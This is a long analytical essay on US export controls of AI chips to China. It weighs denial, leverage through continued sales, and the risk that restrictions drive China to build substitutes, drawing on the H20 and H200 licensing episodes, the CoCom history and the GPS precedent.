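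If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, it would be much further behind Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would have, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to reduce Nvidia's lead in HBM to 11 times by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's better chips to increase its lead in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times. Nvidia would then have about 100 times as much computing power in total.

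McGuire and Epoch AI both forecast that Nvidia's best chip will be about seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei's latest plans make that gap look less likely to last. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that on 17 September 2026 the company moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter. According to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, the 960PR should perform four times as many 4-bit operations per second as the Ascend 950. Nvidia's next chip is 17.5 times ahead of the 950 on the same list, but only a little over four times ahead of the 960PR. This weakens the claim that the quality gap can only widen. The new chips would do much less to close the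 gap in total output, since Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers.

### What the gap means for training and for serving users

Training uses a very large number of chips at once, for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Weaker chips can do the work, but a developer needs more of them, and they spend more time waiting for each other's results. Software matters as well. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. But another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, has since released a model that it trained on domestic chips.

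A national total of chips can mislead, because training a single leading model does not take a whole country's supply. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. In December 2025 the largest data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which match the H100 in processing power but have faster memory. If Beijing gathered a full year of Huawei's production in one place, it would have about three times that capacity on paper. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the right test is whether China can concentrate enough compute in at least one developer, rather than how much it has nationally. Denial on the present scale probably cannot stop China from training one very strong model, but it has a better chance of limiting how many Chinese developers can do so at once and how often they can try again.

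Inference, or running a model for users, makes different demands on a chip. The chip first processes the user's request, which takes mostly arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed matters more. Huawei's chips compare better at this second stage. The Ascend 950 version with faster memory has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300, but half its memory bandwidth. Chinese officials have reportedly told developers to use domestic chips for inference while considering whether to allow them American ones for advanced research.

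But serving a large public takes many chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the Ascend chips with faster memory in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so one customer's data centre would take about half of that year's supply. Nvidia produces the same amount of computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, in less than two days. With a shortage of this kind, China can have good models but cannot offer them as widely, or run as many copies of them, as American companies can with their own.

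### From security instrument to bargaining counter

The second part of the argument is that a government damages a security control by offering to trade it. CSIS makes this case most fully in its study of the export control arms race. American law allows the Commerce Department to control exports for national security or for specific foreign policy aims such as human rights. For decades the United States mostly coordinated its controls with other governments through groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members keep common lists of civilian goods with military uses. The United States did not offer controls as concessions in negotiations over other issues.

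In CSIS's account, the Biden administration stretched this practice by acting alone and on a large scale, and the Trump administration abandoned it in the 2025 trade dispute. Besides the curbs on chip-design software, Washington restricted ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security, and suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. In the June deal, it lifted the new controls, agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip and promised, at least implicitly, not to issue further controls on China.

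CSIS says that this has made the controls lose credibility. It means that other governments are less likely to believe a control serves the purpose Washington gives for it, which is slightly different from doubting a threat. The belief matters most among allies. When the Netherlands or Japan stops its companies from selling chipmaking machines to China, those companies lose customers at once. If Washington then lifts its own controls in return for a trade concession, American companies can return to the Chinese market, while the ally's companies have lost sales for nothing.

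The bargain also restricts Washington. CSIS writes that because export controls were part of the talks that led to the truce of late 2025, the government effectively paused every control that might affect China. Feith writes that in June 2026 the year's additions to the Entity List were on course to be the fewest in a decade, although evidence of smuggling was growing. The pause was not complete, since the rule on remote access followed in November.

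CSIS has better evidence for the pause than for the effect on allies. Its survey covers companies rather than allied governments, and Washington had trouble recruiting partners before it bargained over any controls, which is partly why it acted alone in October 2022. Still, CSIS's reasoning about allies is plausible, since a government that is unsure how long a control will last has less reason to accept the burden of joining it.

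CSIS wants narrower controls that small groups of allies would agree on and revise quickly, while McGuire and Feith want broader controls and stricter enforcement. All three agree that Washington should not trade the controls for economic concessions. Feith wants Congress to make such trades harder, and supports the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would write limits on chip exports into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before it approves sensitive licences. Such a law would make denial more believable, because a president could no longer give the chips away in a private deal. For the same reason, it would weaken any later attempt at coercion, as the 2017 sanctions law did with Russia.

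### Lost revenue

Denial costs American companies sales. McGuire writes that China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei has taken over part of that market and expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese market could reach $67 billion by 2030.

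Triolo worries that companies would have spent the lost revenue on research, so a policy meant to preserve the American lead could erode it. He cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls impose significant costs on the domestic firms whose technology they are meant to protect. He also complains that nobody carried out a cost-benefit analysis before the controls of October 2022. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, conclude that the Biden programme as a whole extended the American lead, as intended, but at an extremely high cost.

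For AI chips, the objection is weaker while supply is short. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so it could probably sell elsewhere any chip it cannot sell in China. Sales to China might even leave American customers with fewer chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines this possibility for Nvidia's H200. IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule on such sales could permit up to a million chips. That many H200s would give China more compute than Huawei's entire output for the year.

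Feith adds that market share in China is the wrong measure of success. American companies also sell cloud services, models and applications, and Chinese firms with better chips would compete with them in other countries. This argument assumes that some American companies' losses can be weighed against others' gains, which a government can do but Nvidia's shareholders may not accept.

The objection is stronger for the companies that make chipmaking tools. Feith himself complains that Japanese and Dutch suppliers still sell to China and undercut American toolmakers, so the American firm loses the order and the Chinese factory gets its machine anyway. He proposes pressing allies to adopt the same limits and, if they refuse, claiming jurisdiction over their products. If neither works, the controls cost American toolmakers revenue but deny China little.

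### Denial without terms

Critics also argue that a target will not behave better if it has nothing to gain by doing so. Bresnick replies that Washington could get little from Beijing in return for easing the controls. Beijing identified its dependence on foreign chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and has spent heavily on domestic production ever since. It knows that the United States could cut off supplies at any time, so a pause in the controls doesn't change its plans. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls.

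CSIS's evidence supports only part of this answer. After Washington lifted the curbs on design software, Beijing kept building up its own suppliers, as Bresnick would expect. But CSIS also finds that the controls sped up the Chinese effort and drew in companies and research institutes that had been less committed to it. Bresnick's claim is safer if limited to the present, when lifting the controls would probably not undo whatever Chinese investment they stimulated.

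If denial won't change China's goals, it can only delay its progress toward them. Bresnick calls the controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the American military time to adapt. Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* defends them as a way to prolong an advantage during a critical period, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded in March 2025 that they could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Estimates of the chip gap can't determine how much the delay is worth, because that depends on what the United States does with it.

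Denial also gives China no reward for refraining from smuggling or from retaliating with its own controls, so Washington has to rely on enforcement and on its ability to absorb the retaliation. CSIS proposes that the two governments discuss standards for adding companies to control lists and removing them. A Chinese company could then get off the Entity List by ending the conduct that put it there, and Washington would not have traded a security measure for an unrelated favour. This could work for individual companies, but the limits on advanced chips apply to all of China, so no company can get them lifted by changing its own conduct.

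## The view that selling chips creates leverage

A government can threaten to cut off only what the other side still buys. If China gets no American chips, as supporters of denial want, the United States can no longer threaten to stop selling them. Some Americans therefore want to keep selling chips to China, or at least to keep China importing them.

People who hold this view have different reasons for it, which call for different policies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, and officials of the second Trump administration argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The administration has also treated export licences as something to trade for concessions. Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wants China to keep importing chips so that the fear of losing them helps deter an attack on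 Taiwan.

### Keeping developers dependent

Huang has said that Nvidia could lose its leading position without sales to China, where Huawei is courting developers, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*. Developers write and tune their programs for one maker's chips and software, so those who move to Huawei have less reason to return to Nvidia. They also bring Huawei revenue and experience.

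Officials have made a similar but more general case. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, said in January 2026 that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials concluded that selling China older chips could slow its push for independence while the United States withheld its newest ones.

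This argument involves no present threat or demand. The leverage would exist only if a later American government chose to use it, and only once Chinese alternatives had fallen so far behind that losing Nvidia would hurt China. That could take years, and China would be able to use the chips in the meantime.

Nvidia's interests and the government's would also diverge if the government tried to use the leverage. Nvidia wants Chinese developers to depend on its chips because dependence brings repeat orders, which a cutoff would end. A government that says the sales strengthen its own industry will find it harder to convince anyone that it would stop them. If it did stop them, Chinese developers would have to move to domestic chips, so the government could probably carry out the threat only once.

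### Licences as goods to trade

Washington can trade export licences for concessions without China depending on American chips in the long term. It refuses a licence that a Chinese company wants now, and offers to grant it if Beijing does something in return, such as licensing exports of rare earths. This is compellence, in which the threat is continued refusal and the deadline comes from the negotiations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Washington used to reject Chinese efforts to negotiate on such terms.

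The trade works only if Beijing values the licence. A licence lets an American company sell chips but doesn't require any Chinese company to buy them, and the Chinese government can block the purchase. If Beijing would rather its companies bought from Huawei, Washington has offered it little.

Using licences for a chip this way is also hard to reconcile with the aim of making Chinese developers dependent on that chip. Washington should supply it reliably if it wants them to depend on it, but as a negotiator it wants them to worry that the supply may stop.

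### Deterring an attack on Taiwan

Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, would restrict chipmaking tools more tightly and leave most of the trade in finished chips alone, so that China could not make enough chips of its own and would have to keep importing them. He compares chips to oil and says the aim is to keep China from becoming OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, rather than to cut off its oil. He is close to the supporters of denial in that he would still keep chips out of Chinese supercomputers, hypersonic missiles and other advanced military systems, and he calls the controls of October 2022 a good starting point.

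Pottinger would restrict much more than the most advanced machines. Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA and Piotech buy power supplies, vacuum systems and other components from American, Japanese and European companies, and he suggests limiting those sales. He would also ban exports of equipment for making 16 to 28 nanometre logic chips, older types still used in cars, consumer electronics and weapons. ASML had a waiting list for some of these machines, so the Dutch government could impose a "soft ban" by having the company serve customers outside China first.

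The threat is that China would lose access to chips and many other Western goods if it attacked Taiwan. This is deterrence because the demand is that China not attack, and there is no deadline.

The threat is also easy to believe, because much of the harm would follow from the war itself. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and many other companies, has most of its production in Taiwan. Pottinger expects Taiwan's factories to struggle after even a quick invasion, because they rely on Taiwanese workers and on daily support from foreign suppliers. American policy can strengthen the threat by keeping China from building a replacement beforehand.

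Pottinger thinks chips are unlikely to be a primary factor in a Chinese decision to invade Taiwan, and writes that if Taiwan's chip industry is a "silicon shield", Beijing does not yet fear it. But he hopes that dependence on imports would make Xi Jinping less optimistic about managing the economic shocks of a war.

The threat to cut off China's chips works only if China keeps receiving them in peacetime, since otherwise it has nothing to lose. AI chips are a weak part of this threat because Washington already withholds the best ones. The restrictions on chipmaking tools, which are meant to keep China dependent, also give Beijing a reason to build its own tools.

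Pottinger's evidence suggests that Beijing wanted to make its own chips regardless of export controls. Chinese guidelines from 2014 set a target of meeting 70 percent of the country's chip demand with domestic production by 2025, and in 2018 Xi complained that others controlled China's key technologies. In 2020 he called for making international production chains more dependent on China, to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. This is the same kind of leverage that Pottinger wants the United States to keep. Tighter controls on chipmaking tools might therefore slow China's effort without being its cause.

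### The H20 ban and its reversal

Washington's handling of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the more powerful H200, has tested how Beijing responds to an offer of supply. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with the Biden administration's limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip there. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), the stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, and the requirement was to last "for the indefinite future". That explanation gave China no way to regain access to the chips, so the ban was a form of denial.

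The restriction lasted about three months. The administration reversed it in July, as agreed in the June trade deal. The Commerce Department began issuing licences in August, in the same week that Huang met Trump.

Chinese officials then raised concerns about security risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its products had no "backdoors" for remote access or control. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) cites reports that Beijing was steering state bodies away from Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in its first quarter to about $50 million in its third. Beijing's discouragement may not explain the whole fall, since it was unclear how many licences Washington had issued.

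### The January 2026 rule and the 25 percent charge

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger offer, since the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Trump said that Xi had responded positively. Chinese officials nevertheless held emergency meetings on whether to allow the chips in, according to tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*, a Croatian account of Reuters reporting. They considered making companies buy a certain proportion of domestic chips with every H200. Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, but Beijing had not yet approved any purchases.

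The American terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip is below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, and if the exporter meets several conditions:

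- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own orders, and the exports must not take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot rent the chips remotely.

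These conditions apply to exporters and their customers. They require nothing of the Chinese government, so the rule itself contains no compellent demand, even though it followed talks between the two governments.

The terms also give Chinese buyers the lowest priority, so a surge in American orders could delay their supply even without a dispute between the governments. This may be sensible protection for American buyers, but it gives Chinese developers reason to doubt that they can rely on Nvidia.

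The 25 percent charge began as a share of Nvidia's revenue from the sales, which the US government would receive in exchange for easing the restrictions, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). In practice the charge is an import tariff. The January rule relaxes the policy only for exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through American territory, where the government can tax them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the tariff covers advanced AI chips that are not for the American technology supply chain.

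The legal form of the charge matters because the US Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports, and a separate statute bars BIS from charging for licences. The Congressional Research Service raises both as possible obstacles to taking a share of licensed sales. A tariff on imports may avoid them, though a court could still consider the charge's purpose.

The tariff gives the US government a financial interest in continued sales, which could make a threat to stop them less believable, though the effect is probably small. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter, and a 25% tariff on that amount would be $600 million.

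### Licences for 879,000 chips, and few known deliveries

Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release of 19 November, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

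A licence only permits a sale, and some of these licences may have overlapped. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that Tencent's approved total was split about equally between Nvidia and AMD, so Tencent may have meant to buy from only one of them. He also reports that the documents mark the approved orders as "not shipped".

Other accounts suggest that deliveries were slow. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" had shipped, according to Quaggin (2026) in the South China Morning Post.

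A Reuters report of November 2026, published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, gives the clearest account of China's own limits on chip imports. Its unnamed sources said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to The Information, officials had told companies in July they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

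The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the company's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October had been for 600,000 chips, each chip would have cost $4,000, about a third of the price of a much weaker Nvidia workstation card. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales, or the sources' count was too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason. Nvidia had several possible reasons. Beijing was blocking most imports, Congress was pressing for tighter controls, BIS had issued its remote-access rule the day before, and Huang, the most vocal advocate of the sales,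 had left the company the previous week.

The halt alone is therefore poor evidence of what Beijing wanted, and the earlier shortfall in deliveries is better. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Chinese officials have said more about American restrictions than about their own. The two ministries that manage the H200 purchases did not answer Reuters' questions. The state-run Global Times (2026) reported that on 17 November the commerce ministry condemned the remote-access rule, saying it interfered with normal trade and disrupted supply chains. Beijing was objecting to American limits on Chinese use of American chips while imposing its own. These positions are compatible if Beijing wants to decide for itself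 how much to rely on American chips.

### Why a buyer might refuse chips it can use

Suppose that buying chips freely would bring China a benefit of 30 but weaken its own chip industry, so that a later cutoff would cause a loss of 100. China gains from buying only if it thinks the chance of a cutoff is below 30 percent. If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, the expected loss of 50 exceeds the benefit, and it does better to refuse.

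The buyer could also buy fewer chips. A smaller purchase might bring a benefit of 25, because the most urgent uses come first, and expose the buyer to a loss of only 40 in a cutoff. If the chance of a cutoff is 50%, the expected loss is 20, so the smaller purchase is worth making. But the supplier's leverage is then 40 instead of 100. The supplier can gain the full 100 only if the buyer trusts it not to use that leverage.

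The limits reported in July resemble this smaller purchase, because they would allow H200s in mainly for the work that Chinese chips did worst. Beijing had good reason to expect interruptions in supply, since Washington had banned H20 sales indefinitely and then allowed them again within months, and its rule on the H200 gave American customers priority.

The halt in shipments then gave Chinese companies another reason for caution, whatever Nvidia's motive. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst quoted by Global Times, said that companies planning to use the H200 for inference would have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper, so his comments may also reflect what Beijing wants companies to conclude.

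The episode does not prove that fear of a cutoff caused the refusal, because Beijing may have wanted only to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers from a better product. The Congressional Research Service points out that China already restricted foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese companies caught up. If protection was the motive, even a perfectly reliable American supplier would have sold only enough to cover what China could not yet make.

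### Chinese companies kept ordering

Supporters of sales can reply that Chinese companies still wanted the chips, whatever their government preferred. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. These cards are weaker than the H200, but American rules allowed their sale. The companies wanted them mainly for inference, which Beijing had wanted done on Chinese chips.

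Prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. After BIS restricted remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. If companies still need American chips this badly, Beijing's import limits may be temporary rationing, and China may remain dependent on them.

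The orders probably overstate the need. Nvidia had told partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for, which gave buyers a reason to ask for more than they wanted. The prices are stronger evidence of need, because someone was apparently willing to pay them.

But a company and its government face different risks. ByteDance gains from every useful chip it buys and bears little of the harm if China's chip industry weakens. Beijing can therefore refuse a dependence that its companies would accept. The companies' demand for chips shows that a cutoff would hurt them, but Washington gains leverage over Beijing only if Beijing is unwilling to let them be hurt.

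The most useful test of whether China is rejecting dependence on American chips or only limiting it would come when Huawei can fill its orders. If Chinese companies still choose Nvidia at similar prices and performance, they depend on its software, not just its scarce hardware. If they switch, much of the present demand came from the shortage. It would also help to know which chips developers prepare their new models for first. An open-source project already lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Huawei systems, but this doesn't show how many companies use those systems.

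Customs and licence records could show how many of the 879,000 chips reached mainland China, and whether Beijing, Washington or Nvidia stopped the rest. Finding out whether Beijing refuses chips because it fears a cutoff or because it wants to protect Chinese chipmakers would require a more reliable supply. Suppose Washington issued licences that it could not easily withdraw for several years. Fear of a cutoff would be the better explanation if Beijing then admitted many more chips, and protection would be if it still refused them.

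Even if China imported large numbers of chips, Washington might not be able to use them to compel or deter it. Washington would have to threaten to cut off chips that China was receiving, and Beijing would have to change its behaviour in response. Beijing was already keeping out most H200 chips itself.

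## The view that restriction breeds substitutes and conflict

Beijing refused to let in most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, roughly as some critics of chip controls would have predicted. They argue that when a government shows it can cut off a supply, everyone who relies on that supply has a reason to find another, so the government's leverage weakens with use. Some also fear that a state that expects to lose something vital may fight before the loss weakens it.

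### How hubs form and why targets leave them

The best-known version of the argument is by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). *Weaponised interdependence* treats much of the world economy as networks, in which the nodes are banks, computers or companies and the links between them carry money, data or goods. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many links, partly because a service is worth more when more people use it. Over time, a few nodes become hubs that handle most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, not to give governments power, but most are in rich countries, above all the United States.

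SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is one of their two main examples. European and American banks founded it in 1973 because they did not want to depend on a system owned by one New York bank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and banks had few practical alternatives.

A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could observe every inmate. To do either, a government needs domestic laws and agencies as well as a hub. The United States, for example, could collect data from American internet companies but had no institutions for making them cut other countries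 off.

Chips fit this scheme fairly well. Export law lets Washington cut buyers off from American chip designers and toolmakers, but it can enforce the controls only if it knows where the chips are and who is using them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) recounts that the Biden administration issued guidelines in 2024 under which cloud companies would report the names and internet addresses of foreign customers. Such surveillance gives Chinese buyers another reason to avoid American chips, and Chinese officials' concern about "backdoors" in the H20 was also about surveillance.

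Leaving a hub is hard for any one user because an alternative is of little use until others join it. Farrell and Newman therefore expect hubs to last, but only while users are better off staying than leaving. Coercion makes staying less attractive. Its targets may then isolate themselves, find hubs of their own to retaliate with, or build a new network. After Western threats in 2014 to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on" and that more countries were looking for alternatives to the dollar.

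Even a small risk of a cutoff can justify building a substitute. Suppose losing a supply would cost a state 100 and building a substitute would cost 15. If the state puts the chance of a cutoff at 10 percent, its expected loss is 10, so the substitute is not worth building. If it then sees another country cut off and raises its estimate to 20 percent, its expected loss rises to 20 and it builds the substitute. A later promise not to cut off supply will not restore the old dependence, because the state has already paid for the substitute.

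The example assumes the state can build a substitute at a known price. For advanced chips, this is the main uncertainty, because a substitute has to keep up with a product that improves every year. Farrell and Newman do not claim to predict which response a target will choose.

### What happened under CoCom

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to restrict technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Lind and Mastanduno conclude from its history that controls spread to more and more goods, let some through anyway, and set allies against each other.

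CoCom's controls spread because officials could not easily separate military from civilian technology. The Bucy Report of 1976, which shaped the Pentagon's list of critical technologies, argued that know-how mattered more than products. It favoured controlling even commercial computers, because their wide use would better prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. Presidents Carter and Reagan also tightened controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the invasion of Afghanistan. The chip controls have widened too, and by December 2024 the US government was claiming authority over certain foreign-made tools on the basis that they contained a single American chip.

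By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Some companies sold willingly, including Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which supplied milling machines that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

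The worst quarrel among the allies came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies too, while Europe was pursuing a pipeline project with the Soviets. European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts.

This history is good evidence about leaks and alliances, but weaker evidence that controls produce substitutes. The Soviet Union never built a competitive chip industry. It copied Western designs, which were out of date by the time its factories could make them. Lind and Mastanduno blame central planning, which gave managers quotas to meet and little to gain from new technology. They also accept that CoCom probably delayed Soviet military development, and cite a 1978 estimate that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to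 five years. A supporter of denial could accept all of this and still think CoCom was worthwhile.

Lind and Mastanduno's pessimism about the present controls therefore depends on how China differs from the Soviet Union. Chinese companies compete in world markets and have learned to make solar cells and batteries well enough to dominate those markets. When Washington cut Huawei off from 7-nanometre chips, the company built its 5G base stations with older 28-nanometre ones. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the controls may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. Their evidence is mostly individual successes and the opinions of people in the industry, which cannot show how China would have done with free access to American chips.

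A better-measured example of substitution comes from the satellite industry. American controls applied to foreign products with American parts, so foreign companies began to design those parts out. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the fall to the controls, although other causes may also have contributed over those seven years.

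### The precedent of GPS

In satellite navigation, states built substitutes because a cutoff was possible. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They expect the same duplication with the most advanced AI models, even among allies. They think assurances of access will be harder to believe this time, because the models belong to companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to a government.

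The GPS case fits the calculation above, because losing navigation in a war would harm armed forces so much that even a slight risk of it would justify the expense. But governments also wanted their own satellites for industrial reasons, so fear of being denied GPS may not explain all of the spending.

A navigation system is also easier to replace than a supply of AI chips, because a second system that can fix a position accurately enough remains useful for years, while a chip that matches Nvidia's best is outdated within a few years. The GPS precedent is therefore better evidence that states will try to replace American chips than that they will succeed.

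### Chips as a bargaining counter

If a buyer can work around a restriction, an offer to lift it is worth less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives several reasons to think this is happening with chips. Smugglers reportedly move them through third countries. Developers are getting more out of each chip by improving their algorithms. Countries also benefit from using AI widely, which does not always require the largest models or the best hardware. In the compliance condition, all of this lowers H, the harm that a cutoff would do.

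The London think tank would keep the controls and add restrictions on cloud access and on the use of models, so that a rival would have to get around several at once. It also accepts that Chinese companies are short of compute. Better algorithms don't close the gap by themselves, because they help developers with many chips as well as those with few. The tripling of H200 server prices in China suggests that a cutoff still hurts, so chips retain some value as a bargaining counter, though that value may be falling.

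Chatham House is more persuasive about Washington's inconsistency. The Trump administration relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress tried to tighten them, which left allies unsure what to plan for and gave Beijing another reason to doubt American concessions.

### What Beijing says about the controls

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. In January 2025, after the United States published the AI Diffusion Rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused it of misusing export controls to maliciously suppress China, according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. He also accused it of ranking countries to maintain its hegemony.

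That May the US Commerce Department warned that companies anywhere in the world might break American rules by using Huawei's Ascend chips. China's commerce ministry answered that Washington was abusing export controls "to contain and suppress China" (English version published in Bishop, 2025, *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*). The ministry called the guidance "unilateral bullying" and added that anyone who helped carry it out might be breaking Chinese law.

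CSIS sums up Beijing's view of the 2022 controls as "economic coercion", but neither statement uses that phrase. The distinction between coercion and containment matters because a government that saw only containment, which no concession would end, would put its effort into substitutes. Beijing bargained over the curbs on design software in 2025, however, so it evidently thinks some controls are negotiable.

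Some Chinese analysts see US policy as containment even when Washington loosens its rules. After the United States moved to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and approve large chip sales to the Middle East, researchers at an institute affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security published an article about the "Trump 2.0 Era" of AI containment.

Official statements are also meant to win over other governments, so they are imperfect evidence of what China's leaders believe. Bishop suspects that some of the anger over the Ascend guidance came from ambition. He suggests that after DeepSeek's success, the leadership may have seen a chance to spread free Chinese models around the world. A ban on using Chinese chips abroad would make that harder.

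### China's search for self-reliance before 2022

Supporters of denial reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. Pottinger cites the 2014 production target and Xi's remarks of 2018 and 2020. Supporters can also point to a national fund that the state set up in 2014 to invest in chip companies. In May 2015 the state also made chips a priority in Made in China 2025, its plan for advanced industry.

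The policies of 2014 and 2015 are the strongest part of this reply. By 2018 Washington had begun to cut off individual Chinese companies. It barred ZTE, a telecommunications company, from buying American products because ZTE had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Farrell and Newman write that the ban appears to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. The first Trump administration then restricted Huawei. Xi's statements in 2018 and 2020 may therefore have been partly a response to American pressure.

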